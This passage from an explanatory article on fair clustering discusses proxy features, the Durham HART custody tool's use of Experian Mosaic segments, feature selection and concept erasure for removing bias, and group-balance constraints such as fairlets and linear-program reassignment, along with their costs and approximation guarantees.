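Karra and colleagues ran k-means on each dataset, then two fair methods. One keeps each group's share of every cluster close to its share of the data. The other, Fair-Lloyd (Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala, 2020, *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*), reduces the average squared distance to cluster centres for whichever group has the higher average. Karra and colleagues then paired the clusters from each fair method with the original clusters so that the total overlap was as large as possible, and counted a person as moved if their new cluster was not paired with their old one.

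For each person who moved, they calculated a counterfactual: the smallest change in features that would have taken that person across the original boundary into the cluster in question. The boundary between two k-means clusters lies halfway between their centres, at a right angle to the line joining them. For someone at x, with old centre c, target centre c′ and midpoint m, the distance to it is

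|(x − m) · (c′ − c)| / ‖c′ − c‖

In the example of the four jobseekers, suppose the original clustering splits them by sex and the fair version splits them by support. Two of the four change clusters, for instance the woman at (0, 4) and the man at (10, 0). The original boundary is at five years of employment, so she would need five more years to reach it and he would need five fewer. The change is entirely in employment, which correctly identifies employment as the proxy.

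On the real data, the method that controls group shares improved balance in all four datasets, for every number of clusters tried. Fair-Lloyd nearly equalised the groups' average costs on Student and Bank, left a visible gap on Adult with seven clusters, and failed for most numbers of clusters on Credit Card. It changed the original clusters less than the other method on every dataset and generally moved fewer people, but those people were generally further from the boundary, so they would have had to change more. The disadvantaged group did not always bear more of the burden. In the Adult data, women had the higher average cost, yet for some numbers of clusters more men than women moved, and the men were further from their new clusters.

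Karra and colleagues then broke the counterfactuals down by feature, using five clusters on the Adult data. Marital status came first in every case.

| Share of the change due to marital status | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Method that controls group shares | 35.8% | 53.8% |
| Fair-Lloyd | 55.3% | 48.7% |

With sex withheld, 13 features remain, so an even split would give each about 8%. The paper says marital status's share rises further under Fair-Lloyd, but it rose only for women and fell for men. Karra and colleagues conclude that marital status is a strong proxy for sex even when sex is absent from the data.

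Marital status probably does act as a proxy for sex, but the measure supports this less directly than it appears to. The shortest route across a boundary runs parallel to the line between the two cluster centres. A feature's share of the change is therefore its share of the squared distance between those centres, and it is the same for everyone who moves between the same two clusters. A high share for marital status shows that it dominates the boundaries people crossed, but the share would be high even if women and men had identical marital histories. Calling marital status a proxy also requires evidence that it differs by sex in this sample, which the paper does not report.

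The shares, like all k-means results, also depend on how the features are scaled and the categories coded, which the paper does not describe. Karra and colleagues presumably did some rescaling, because the Adult data include capital gains in dollars, which would otherwise have far outweighed a handful of marital categories. A counterfactual that moves someone partway from one marital status to another also describes a change nobody could make. The paper leaves limits on which features may change to future work.

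*UniFair* (2026) later used the distance to the boundary as a fairness measure. It averages the distance within each protected group, on the reasoning that a clustering's average cost does not measure how close a group's members are to being assigned to another cluster.

### Marketing segments in a custody suite

Chierichetti and colleagues mention that analysts commonly add a record's cluster as a new feature for a later model, so an unfair cluster can become an unfair input. A documented case comes from a police force in the north-east of England.

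University of Cambridge researchers installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) at Durham Constabulary in mid-2016, according to the university's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. HART sorted arrested people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), co-written by people from the force and from Cambridge, reports that HART was trained on about 104,000 custody events and used 34 predictors, most of them about criminal history. People with a moderate forecast were eligible for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Custody officers still made the final decision.

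One of the 34 predictors, the Mosaic code, was itself a cluster label. Mosaic, a product of the credit-reference company Experian, divides British households into segments for marketing and for planning public services. An Experian brochure describes 66 types, with more than 450 input variables "for clustering and interpretation". *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought the force's use of Mosaic to public attention. It includes a statement from Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, confirming that the Mosaic code was a variable in the initial model.

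One of these segments was called "Asian Heritage". An Experian presentation obtained by Big Brother Watch lists names linked to ethnicity among the data behind Mosaic, along with benefits, health data and exam results. Experian may have used some of these variables only to describe the segments after forming them, so the list does not prove that names shaped the clusters.

Once the label entered HART, the lemma about clustering no longer helped, because HART was a supervised model trained on recorded offending. Bias in those records could return through the label, as pay discrimination returns through occupation. Kent and colleagues use HART to illustrate that removing race does not stop a complex model from learning it by proxy. Oswald and her co-authors saw a related danger in postcodes, in a passage quoted in Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*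 (2018). If police concentrate on high-risk postcodes, they make more arrests there, and those arrests are used to train the next version of the model. Oswald and her co-authors planned to remove one of the two postcode predictors.

In March 2018, the criminologist Rowe (2018) reported in *AI profiling* that the force had to alter the tool over concerns that it could discriminate against poor people. Big Brother Watch (2019) learned from a freedom-of-information request that Durham dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the April exposé. Durham stopped using HART altogether in 2021, citing the resources needed to keep it up to date and properly overseen. By then it had assessed 12,200 people, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*. None of these accounts measures how much the Mosaic code changed anyone's forecast, and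 the effect may have been small because the model had 33 other predictors.

Experian later renamed several segments. "Asian Heritage" became "Large Family Living", and its description now mentions "a strong community identity" instead of a South Asian tradition. Big Brother Watch considers the change cosmetic. If the segment still contains mostly the same households, it is still linked to ethnicity, but the new name makes that link harder to see.

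## Can careful choice of features keep the bias out?

Clustering on different features might change which households are in a segment, while renaming the segment does not. The simplest way to choose features is to measure how strongly each one depends on the protected attribute, drop the most dependent ones, and cluster on the rest. The remaining features keep their ordinary meaning, so people can still understand a tree built on them.

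### Measuring dependence

Correlation is the obvious measure, but it mostly picks up straight-line relationships. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms*, can detect any kind. It compares two tables. K records how similar each pair of people is on the feature, and L how similar they are on the protected attribute. For n people,

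HSIC = (1/n²) × trace(K H L H)

Multiplying by H subtracts the row and column averages, and the trace adds up the products of matching entries. The result is large when people with similar values of the feature also tend to be in the same group.

The function that scores similarity is called a kernel, and the choice of kernel matters. The table below uses the four jobseekers and adds a third feature, the change in their weekly working hours over the past year. One kernel multiplies the two people's values. The other gives 1 if the values are equal and 0 if not. (For sex, L uses the second kernel throughout.)

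| Feature | Women | Men | HSIC, product kernel | HSIC, equal-or-not kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of employment | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| Hours of support | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in hours | −5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The product kernel misses the third feature because it only detects differences in averages, and both averages are zero. As Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, if the kernels are "characteristic", HSIC is zero only under full independence. The product kernel is not characteristic for measurements like these, but the usual choice, the RBF kernel, is. Its similarity score falls smoothly towards zero as two values move apart.

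Units matter here too, since recording employment in months raises the 12.5 to 1,800. For this reason, Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023) use a rescaled version of HSIC in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*. They screen one feature at a time for dependence on a recorded outcome, such as reoffending. For clustering, an analyst would replace the outcome with the protected attribute. The paper sets its cut-off at the median score, so about half of the features will always reach it, however weak the dependence.

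### Three ways a screen can miss

The change-in-hours feature shows the first way. In a larger population with the same pattern, every man would be at 0 and the women would be split evenly between −5 and 5. With k = 3, k-means would put its centres at −5, 0 and 5, exactly where the data points lie, so all the men would be in the middle cluster and all the women in the outer two. A screen based on correlation would pass this feature, but HSIC with an RBF kernel would flag it.

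If features are screened one at a time, no kernel helps with the second failure. For example, a firm might have two sites and two shifts, with women working days and men working nights at the north site, and the reverse at the south site. All four combinations of site and shift are equally common. Neither site nor shift alone predicts sex, but together they determine it exactly. Four clusters on these two features will be the four combinations, each of one sex, and a tree that splits on site and then shift describes them perfectly. With k = 2 the same features give balanced clusters, because k-means then splits by site or by shift alone. So a set of features can be harmless for one number of clusters and separate the groups completely for another. Measuring HSIC on the pair would reveal the problem. HSIC is 0 for each feature alone, but 0.125 for the pair if only people who match on both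 features count as alike. But forty features have 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and the dependence could involve an even larger combination.

The third failure is that small gaps add up. The hundred weak proxies together nearly reproduced the split by sex, but each has a correlation of only about 0.15 with sex, so a screen that drops features with correlations above 0.3 would keep all hundred.

In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) applied that threshold to a US census dataset, removing age and every column whose correlation with age exceeded 0.3. This left 25 of 40 columns, and the strongest remaining correlation with age was 0.27. They then fitted a self-organising map, a grid of typical records arranged so that neighbours on the grid are alike. One axis of the result, the distance from each person to the nearest typical record, had a rank correlation of 0.83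 with age. Five other, more common ways of summarising the same data reached at most 0.36. The result shows that a lot of information about age remained after the filtering, but not that k-means would have used it.

### Choosing the whole set at once

Fairness-aware unsupervised feature selection (FUFS), from Xing, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Fairness-Aware Unsupervised Feature Selection*, scores the selected features as a set. It looks for a subset that preserves the similarities between people in the full data while depending as little as possible on the protected attribute. It minimises

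−tr(H K H Kᴹ) + α · tr(H Kᴹ H Kᴾ) − α · tr(H Kᴳ H Kᴾ)

Each trace is an HSIC without the division by n². K is the similarity table for all the unprotected features, Kᴹ for the selected ones and Kᴾ for the protected attribute. The first term rewards a selection that keeps the original similarities, and the second penalises one that depends on the protected attribute. Kᴳ is the table for a second, small set of features that FUFS leaves out of the selection. The third term rewards filling that set with strong proxies for the protected attribute. The analyst sets α, the weight on fairness.

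There are about 10²⁰ ways to pick 15 features out of 147, so FUFS does not try them all. It gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the two sets and adds a penalty on the total weight. It then adjusts the weights step by step until the objective stops improving, and keeps the features with the highest weights in the first set.

Because Kᴹ covers all the selected features together, site and shift would raise the penalty as a pair. But with hundreds of features selected, one pair hardly changes how similar two people are, so the penalty for it would probably be tiny. The first term also works against the penalty, because it preserves the original similarities whatever produced them. If half the columns are proxies, it rewards keeping some of them.

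Xing and colleagues compared FUFS with five feature-selection methods that ignore fairness. They ran k-means with two clusters on the features each method selected from four datasets. Accuracy is the share of cases whose cluster matches a known class, such as a high or low rate of violent crime.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Accuracy: FUFS / best other | Lowest group share: FUFS / best other |
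|---|---|---|---|
| 2,215 US communities | Share of African American residents | 0.758 / 0.774 | 0.204 / 0.208 |
| 6,504 adolescents | Sex | 0.553 / 0.562 | 0.407 / 0.380 |
| 2,437 Google+ users | Gender | 0.721 / 0.724 | 0.301 / 0.228 |
| 200 online comments | "Female" identity label | 0.701 / 0.803 | 0.409 / 0.334 |

The last column shows what the paper calls "Balance", the smallest share that any group has in any cluster. With two groups, it cannot exceed 0.5. A Balance of 0.409 means that, in the least balanced cluster, the smaller group's count divided by the larger's is about 0.69.

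FUFS had the more even clusters on three of the four datasets and lost little accuracy on three. However, these figures make every method look better than it is, because Xing and colleagues tried seven sizes of selection, from 10% to 40% of the features, and reported the best result for each measure separately. On the comments, FUFS reached its best accuracy with 40% of the features and its best group share with 15%, so no single clustering had both. They also left out the obvious baseline, k-means on all the features, so we can't tell whether selecting features made the clusters any fairer than using them all.

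There was also little quality to lose. A second measure, normalised mutual information, is 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the known classes and 1 when they match them. FUFS scored 0.013 on the adolescents and 0.008 on the comments, and no method scored above 0.013 on either. In *Towards Truly Unsupervised Evaluation of Feature Selection*, Arshad, Rajabinasab and Zimek (2026) argue that comparing clusters with class labels is really supervised evaluation, and they propose a method that needs no labels. Their objection seems fair, because nobody has shown that a good clustering of adolescents should reproduce a cut-off on a vocabulary test.

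FUFS seems to have had no direct successor for clustering. Newer work on fair feature selection evaluates the chosen features by the accuracy and fairness of a classifier that uses them. *Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (2024), for example, does this for features that arrive over time.

### Replacing the features instead

Deep fair clustering keeps no feature as it is. A neural network, the encoder, turns each record X into a new list of numbers Z, and the algorithm clusters on Z. Zhang (2024), in *From Discrete to Continuous*, trains the encoder to maximise

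I(Z; X) + α · I(Z; C) − β · I(Z; G)

where C is the cluster, G the protected attribute and I the mutual information, which is zero only when two things are independent. The first term keeps Z informative about the record, the second makes the clusters compact, and the third removes the protected attribute. Since the cluster depends on the record only through Z, I(C; G) can never exceed I(Z; G). If Z held no information about the group, neither would any clustering made from it, whatever the number of clusters. That would rule out all three failures above.

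I(Z; G) is hard to compute, so Zhang trains a second network to predict the group from Z and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. On US census tracts, with the share of women in the tract as the protected attribute, the dependence between clusters and attribute was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 4.8 and 9.8 for two earlier deep methods. On a dataset of communities and crime, with the share of one racial group as the attribute, it was 10.5, compared with 33.7 and 35.3. Zhang's method was also more accurate than the earlier methods on both datasets. However, the earlier methods accept only categories, so Zhang had to cut the shares into two classes for them, which put them at a disadvantage. A dependence of 10.5 also means that some bias remains, and a stronger network might still predict the group from Z where the small one fails.

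The earlier methods aim only to make the final clusters independent of the protected attribute. Zhang found that the representations behind those clusters still depended noticeably on it. Re-clustering the same representations into a different number of clusters could therefore produce unfair clusters again. *Deep Fair Multi-View Clustering with Attention KAN* (Xu, 2025) continues this line of work with data that describe each case in several ways.

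A tree built on Z is harder to read than one built on the original features, because it might split on "coordinate 3 ≤ 0.7", where coordinate 3 is a complicated function of every original feature. Xing and colleagues give this as a reason to select features in high-stakes uses instead of learning new ones.

Simpler transformations have the same drawback. *Fair Clustering via Alignment* (2025) moves the protected groups into a common space, clusters there, and proves that the best clustering in that space is also the best fair clustering of the original data. For the four jobseekers, this could mean moving the woman and the man who need no support to their midpoint, (5, 0), and the other two to (5, 4). K-means then splits them by support. But "aligned employment" is now 5 for everyone, which matches nobody's work history, and on realistic data a person's aligned value depends on their group.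 A caseworker could not check a rule that uses aligned values against a client's file without knowing the client's sex.

### What erasure leaves behind

The best-known warning about cleaned-up representations comes from a clustering test. A word embedding gives each word a list of coordinates so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) proposed "debiasing" embeddings by finding the direction from "she" to "he" and setting every gender-neutral word's position along it to zero. Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead trained an embedding to gather the gender information in one coordinate, which users could then drop.

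Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, excluding openly gendered ones such as "mother", and split them into two clusters with k-means. In the two sets of word embeddings they tested, the clusters matched the words' gender leaning 99.9% and 100% of the time before debiasing, and 92.5% and 85.6% after. Chance would give about 50%. These were the most extreme words, so the figures would be lower for ordinary ones. But the clusters persist for a general reason. Removing one direction removes only one term from the squared distance between words, and the other terms still keep "nurse" near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

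Later methods come with proofs. *LEACE* (2023) shows that the features give a linear predictor no information about group membership if and only if every group has the same average on every feature. It also gives a formula for equalizing the averages with the smallest possible change to the data. With two clusters, equal averages keep k-means from splitting the data exactly along group lines, because that split no longer reduces the total squared distance that k-means minimizes.

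Uneven clusters remain possible, even with k = 2. Suppose that eight of ten women and two of ten men spend 20 hours a week caring for children or relatives, and everyone else spends none. Subtracting each sex's own average (16 and 4) brings both averages to zero, so the hours no longer help a linear predictor predict sex. The women's values are now 4 and −16, and the men's are 16 and −4. K-means still puts eight women and two men in one cluster and two women and eight men in the other, just as it did before the subtraction. With k = 3, the groups can even remain completely separated. In the example with values of −5, 0 and 5, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would leave the data unchanged. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also gives an example in which a curved boundary can still separate the two groups after LEACE.

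Newer methods aim to make the representation fully independent of the group. Akbari and colleagues train a series of encoders that reduce the HSIC between the two while preserving information useful for a task. They report that nonlinear predictors that recovered the attribute after earlier erasure methods fail against theirs, and that their representations stay more useful at every level of erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that previous nonlinear methods offered limited guarantees, and proves one for representations that are independent of the group and still allow the original to be reconstructed. Such theorems assume independence, which a trained network reaches only approximately and on a sample, so anyone who clusters the result should still count how many members of each group end up in each cluster.

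### Filter before the reference clustering

An analyst may decide that employment history is a proxy and exclude it from the splits in a threshold tree. But if k-means has already used employment history to form the reference clustering, the tree-building algorithm will search for other features that reproduce the same clusters.

In a small example, ten women have 0 years of unbroken employment and ten men have 10. Half of each sex need no support and half need four hours a week. One woman and nine men are looking for full-time work, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. K-means on all three features separates the sexes, because employment dominates the distances. IMM then builds a tree without using employment. Both k-means centres have the same average support hours, so no cut on support can separate them, and IMM has to cut on whether the person is looking for full-time work. This cut misplaces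 only two people relative to the k-means clusters, giving one cluster of nine women and one man and another of one woman and nine men.

If the analyst removes employment before running k-means, the largest remaining differences are in support hours. K-means then splits on those, and the tree uses the rule "support ≤ 2 hours".

| Employment removed | The tree asks about | Women and men in each cluster |
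|---|---|---|
| From the tree only | Full-time work | 9 and 1; 1 and 9 |
| Before k-means | Support hours | 5 and 5; 5 and 5 |

The tree could use the same two features in both cases. The first tree looks unbiased because it doesn't use employment history, but it reproduces a division that employment history created.

Filtering features early does not by itself make the result readable, since k-means on fewer features is still k-means, as Frost and colleagues point out. A tree still has to be built after the features are filtered and the data is clustered. Xing and colleagues stopped after clustering, so their results do not show how well a tree would describe the clusters. The composition of the tree's leaves also needs checking against the protected attribute, because the filter may have missed some sources of bias.

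### When the proxy is also useful

A proxy can also contain information that a service needs. In the earlier example, a job centre may need to know people's care hours if it wants to offer childcare. If care hours were the only feature, LEACE would have to set everyone to the average of 10, and the centre couldn't tell who needs childcare. Dropping the feature has the same effect. Similarly, Pelegrina and colleagues note that a recruitment platform should normally ignore physical disability, but some jobs require particular physical abilities.

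He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods. When a yes/no task and a yes/no sensitive attribute are statistically associated, erasing the attribute across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute detectable among people with the same task label. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages only among people with the same label. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic usefulness that LEACE had lost, and among patients with the same diagnosis, chest tubes were about as hard to detect as with LEACE.

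The same idea could carry over to clustering. An analyst would keep care hours as a legitimate feature and remove from the other features whatever still distinguishes women from men with equal care hours. Clusters based on care would remain 80% one sex. Care hours alone would also still predict sex fairly well. By the formula of He and colleagues, a random woman would have more care hours than a random man 80% of the time, counting ties as half.

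Which features are legitimate depends on what the clusters are for, so an analyst cannot settle the question with a measure of dependence. In the causal terms of Bayer and colleagues, the analyst chooses which indirect effects to accept. For example, if the clusters determine who is offered childcare, deleting care hours mostly hurts women who need it, but keeping care hours could shut the same women out of job interviews if the clusters are used to offer those instead.

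## Can every cluster be required to contain each group in proportion?

An analyst who filters features learns whether it worked only by counting how many members of each group ended up in each cluster. With a group-balance constraint, the analyst instead decides in advance how mixed every cluster must be, and the algorithm looks for the clustering that meets this requirement with the lowest objective value. Chierichetti and colleagues introduced the constraint for two groups, and later work extended it to more.

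### Three versions of the rule

Their measure is balance. For a cluster with w women and m men,

balance = min(w/m, m/w)

A cluster with equal numbers of men and women has a balance of 1, and a single-sex cluster has a balance of 0. The balance of a clustering is the lowest balance of any of its clusters, and it can never exceed the balance of the whole dataset. The Adult census data has 32,650 men and 16,192 women, so no clustering of it can have a balance above 0.496.

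Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, allow any number of groups and give each group g a lower and an upper limit on its share of every cluster:

β_g ≤ (members of g in the cluster) / (everyone in the cluster) ≤ α_g

In their experiments, they derive both limits from r_g, the group's share of the whole dataset, using a single tolerance δ. The lower limit is (1 − δ)r_g and the upper limit is r_g/(1 − δ). With δ = 0, every cluster must match the dataset's proportions exactly, and with δ = 1 there is no constraint. They mostly use δ = 0.2, following the "80% rule" in American discrimination law. Women are 33.2% of the Adult data, so their share of each cluster would have to be between 26.5% and 41.4%.

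A third version requires that, in every cluster, no group outnumber another by more than a factor of t. Vakilian (2026), in *Tight Approximations for Pairwise Fair Clustering via Scalar Repair on Tree Embeddings*, favours this pairwise rule because the analyst has to justify only one number and can easily tell whether the rule can be met, which is possible exactly when the whole dataset meets it. Limits set separately for each group, by contrast, can contradict one another without anyone noticing.

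For two groups, the pairwise rule is the same as requiring a balance of at least 1/t. With three or more groups of unequal size, it can be very loose. Mantuano and colleagues use a sample of 5,000 bank customers, of whom 3,010 are married, 1,415 single and 575 divorced. Married people outnumber divorced people by 5.2 to 1, so t must be at least that high. With t = 6, the rule allows one cluster of 80 married, 480 single and 80 divorced customers and a second cluster of everyone else.

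| Group | Share of the data | Limits with δ = 0.2 | Share of the first cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 60.2% | 48.2% to 75.3% | 12.5% |
| Single | 28.3% | 22.6% to 35.4% | 75.0% |
| Divorced | 11.5% | 9.2% to 14.4% | 12.5% |

Both clusters pass the pairwise test, although three-quarters of the first one is single. Limits on shares would reject it. (Whether an even mix does anyone any good depends on what the clusters are for.)

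### What the constraint changes

All three versions require the analyst to use each person's group membership, despite the legal principle that decisions should not explicitly use protected attributes. Without data on sex, for example, an algorithm cannot count the women and men in each cluster, so it cannot guarantee anything about those counts.

The constraint also means that the centres no longer determine the clusters. In ordinary clustering they do, because each person joins the nearest centre. In the example of the four jobseekers, the women are at (0, 0) and (0, 4), the men are at (10, 0) and (10, 4), and the k-means centres are at (0, 2) and (10, 2). Each person is 2 away from the nearest centre and about 10.2 away from the other. If each cluster must have as many women as men, any assignment to these centres puts two of the four people with the farther one. For those two, it is false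 that they are closer to their cluster's centre than to the others, which is the usual explanation of a k-means cluster.

Moving the centres to (5, 0) and (5, 4) solves the problem here, because each balanced cluster then consists of the people nearest to its centre. On other data, even the best fair clustering may assign some people to a centre that isn't their nearest. An algorithm therefore has to choose both the centres and the assignment.

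The price of fairness is the cost of the best fair clustering divided by the cost of the best unconstrained one. (Chierichetti and colleagues use the inverse ratio.) For the four jobseekers, the price is 100/16 = 6.25 under k-means, but 2.5 under k-median or k-centre.

The price has no upper limit. If the men had 20 years of unbroken employment instead of 10, the balanced split would cost 400 and the split by sex would still cost 16, a price of 25. The price rises as the features separate the groups more cleanly. For the six jobseekers used earlier to build a tree, where A, B and E are women and C, D and F are men, the best perfectly balanced clustering costs 117, compared with 96 without the balance requirement, a price of only 1.22.

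### Fairlets

Chierichetti and colleagues reduce fair clustering to ordinary clustering by first sorting people into the smallest sets that are already balanced, called fairlets. If there are equal numbers of women and men and the required balance is 1, each fairlet contains one woman and one man.

1. Measure the distance between every woman and every man.
2. Pair them off so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. (For k-centre, make the longest distance within any pair as short as possible.)
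3. Let one member of each pair represent both.
4. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the representatives, and put everyone in their representative's cluster.

The final clusters are balanced because they consist of whole pairs. More generally, the union of two sets is at least as balanced as the less balanced of the two.

The four jobseekers can pair off in two ways. Pairing people with the same support hours gives a total distance of 10 + 10 = 20, and pairing them diagonally gives about 21.5. The first total is smaller, and since the two pairs are already two clusters, the fourth step changes nothing. The result is the split by support hours, with its k-means cost of 100.

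The six jobseekers form three pairs, so two pairs have to merge to make two clusters. The shortest pairing is A with C, B with D and E with F, with a total distance of about 17.7. If the women represent the pairs, A and B are the closest representatives, at a distance of 6, so their pairs merge and E and F form the other cluster. The k-means cost is 117, the lowest possible for perfectly balanced clusters.

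When the analyst requires a balance of only 1/t′, for a whole number t′, a fairlet may contain one person from one group and up to t′ from the other. Simple pairing no longer works, so the algorithm solves a minimum-cost flow problem, the kind used to find the cheapest way to ship goods through a network. Here, the solver links people in one group to people in the other, giving each person at least one link and at most t′, and minimizes the total distance across all links. The links in the best solution always form stars, each with one person in the middle and members of the other group around them, and each star becomes a fairlet.

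The resulting clustering is provably close to the best fair one. The k-centre objective is to minimise the largest distance from any person to their centre. Suppose this distance is D in the best fair clustering. Any fair clustering can be broken up into fairlets, so the best fairlets put everyone within D of their representative. A standard k-centre algorithm then puts every representative within 2D of a centre. A person's distance to the centre is at most the sum of these two distances, so it is at most 3D.

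| Required balance | k-centre cost, at most | k-median cost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times the fair optimum | about 3.73 times |
| 1/2 | 4 times | about 4.73 times |
| 1/t′ | 4 times | about t′ + 2.73 times |

The k-median bound gets worse as the constraint gets looser, even though loosening the constraint can only lower the optimum. This happens because the best pairs are easy to find, but the flow algorithm finds only approximately optimal fairlets when they contain more than two people. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that finding the best fairlets is NP-hard when t′ is 3 or more, which allows groups of four, whatever clustering method is used afterwards.

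The original method is also slow, since it compares every woman with every man. *Scalable Fair Clustering* (Backurs, Indyk and colleagues, 2019) presents a method whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of people. It lays a randomly shifted grid over the data and repeatedly divides the cells until they are tiny. Starting from the largest cells, it forms as few fairlets as it can from people in different sub-cells and leaves everyone else to form fairlets within smaller cells, where people are closer together. The guarantee is weaker, with a factor that grows with the number of features and the logarithm of the number of people. In experiments, the clusters were about as good as those of the original method. The faster method also accepts ratios such as 9 to 10, which the original cannot handle without discarding people.

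### Reassigning people to fixed centres

Bera and colleagues work in the opposite order. They run any ordinary clustering algorithm, keep its centres, and then decide again who goes where. Let x(v, f) be the fraction of person v assigned to centre f. A linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently, chooses these fractions to minimise

Σ over people v and centres f of x(v, f) · d(v, f)^p

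where p is 1 for k-median and 2 for k-means. Each person's fractions must add up to 1, and at every centre each group's share must be within its limits.

For the six jobseekers, the k-means centres are (2, 2) and (8, 8). The ordinary clusters are A, B and C, with two women and one man, and D, E and F, with one woman and two men. Suppose the analyst requires equal numbers of women and men in each cluster. The smallest increase in total squared distance comes from moving B to the second centre, which raises B's squared distance from 20 to 68 and the total from 96 to 144. (Moving D to the first centre instead gives the same total.) If each centre then moves to the average of its new members, the total falls to 117, the lowest possible for two balanced clusters here.

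Centres chosen without regard to fairness could be in the wrong places, but this can only do limited damage. Suppose the ordinary algorithm's cost is at most ρ times the best unconstrained cost. Take the best fair clustering, which nobody knows, and send each of its clusters as a whole to whichever ordinary centre is nearest to that cluster's own centre. The limits still hold, because merging clusters that are 30% and 45% women gives one that is somewhere in between. Now consider a person v whose centre is c* in the best fair clustering and c in the ordinary one, and who ends up at c′. Since c′ is the ordinary centre nearest to c*,

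d(v, c′) ≤ d(v, c\*) + d(c\*, c′) ≤ d(v, c\*) + d(c\*, c) ≤ 2d(v, c\*) + d(v, c)

Adding this up over everyone gives at most twice the fair optimum plus the objective value of the ordinary clustering. That value is at most ρ times the unconstrained optimum, which is no higher than the fair optimum. So some fair assignment to the ordinary centres has an objective value of at most (ρ + 2) times the fair optimum, and solving the linear program gives one with a value at least as low.

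For k-means, this argument applies to the square root of the cost, so if the ordinary clustering is optimal, the bound is 3² = 9 times the fair optimum. For the four jobseekers, every balanced assignment to the k-means centres costs 216, which is 2.16 times the fair optimum of 100.

The program might assign 10.4 people to a centre, 4.2 of them women, but each real person has to go to a single cluster. Bera and colleagues round the fractions without increasing the clustering objective, but the rounded counts can miss the limits slightly. If nobody belongs to more than one protected group, each count is off by at most 3 people. In their experiments, more than 99% of the program's values were already whole numbers, and the largest violation was about 3. Ordinary k-means broke the limits by as many as 773 people on census data.

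A violation of three people makes little difference in a cluster of 500, but in a small cluster, as Vakilian points out, being off by even one person can remove a group altogether. Removing the violation entirely is difficult because, even with the centres fixed, it is NP-hard to decide whether any assignment meets all the limits exactly.

### People in several groups

Most people belong to several protected groups at once. The linear program counts a Black woman, for example, towards the limits for both women and Black people. If each person belongs to at most Δ groups, a cluster can miss a limit by at most 4Δ + 3 people, which is 11 when the groups come from sex and race (Δ = 2).

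Bera and colleagues found that controlling one attribute could leave another badly skewed. On census data, controlling race also balanced the clusters by sex, but controlling sex left large differences by race. Controlling both often made the clustering objective only slightly worse than controlling one.

Separate limits for sex and race can still miss combinations of the two. If a dataset has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, one cluster could contain all the Black women and white men, and the other all the Black men and white women. Each cluster would be half female and half Black, so it would meet every limit, although no Black woman would share a cluster with a Black man or a white woman. The analyst can prevent this by treating each combination as its own group. But each added yes/no attribute doubles the number of combinations, and some will have too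 few members to spread over all the clusters.

### The price on real data

Bera and colleagues measured how much fairness constraints raise the k-means objective on records of bank customers, credit card holders and people in the US census, controlling two attributes at a time with δ = 0.2. For up to ten clusters, the objective was at most 15% higher for the fair clustering than for the ordinary one. On the credit card data it was at most 6% higher, even though ordinary k-means had broken the limits by as many as 192 people. Apparently the ordinary centres were already well placed, and it was enough to move a modest number of people between them.

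Requiring each group in proportion probably raises the clustering cost by a larger percentage when there are more clusters, so an analyst who wants thirty segments is likely to see an increase of more than 15%. The ordinary cost keeps falling as clusters are added, because more people have a centre nearby. The fair cost cannot fall as far, because every cluster has to include people from each group. In the experiments of Chierichetti and colleagues, the fair cost levelled off at the cost of the fairlets themselves. The ordinary clusters became less balanced as their number grew, and in four of the six tests at least one cluster eventually contained only one group.

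Reassignment also appears to beat fairlets on cost. With 20 k-median clusters and a required balance of 0.5, Bera and colleagues report these costs:

| Data | Reassignment | Original fairlets | Fast fairlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bank records | 243,000 | 555,000 | 603,000 |
| 600 census records | 4.24 million | 36.5 million | 24.1 million |

The fairlet figures were copied from the paper by Backurs and colleagues, without rerunning the methods, so the samples may differ. The census figures are also weak evidence about social groups. A cost of 4.24 million is an average distance of about 7,000 per person, which cannot come from age, years of education or weekly hours. It must come from the other two features, capital gains in dollars and "final weight", a survey weight that gives the number of people each record represents. When the clusters mostly reflect a survey weight, mixing the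 sexes adds little to the clustering cost.

### How close to the optimum can an algorithm get?

For fair k-means, theorists have lowered the guaranteed factor from 9 times the optimum to 5 and now to 3. In *A (3 + ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound*, Cheng, Mo and colleagues proved in September 2026 that 3 is the limit for polynomial-time algorithms when the number of features is fixed and people may be split between clusters. Such an algorithm can guarantee a factor as close to 3 as the analyst likes, but none can guarantee a factor below 3 unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

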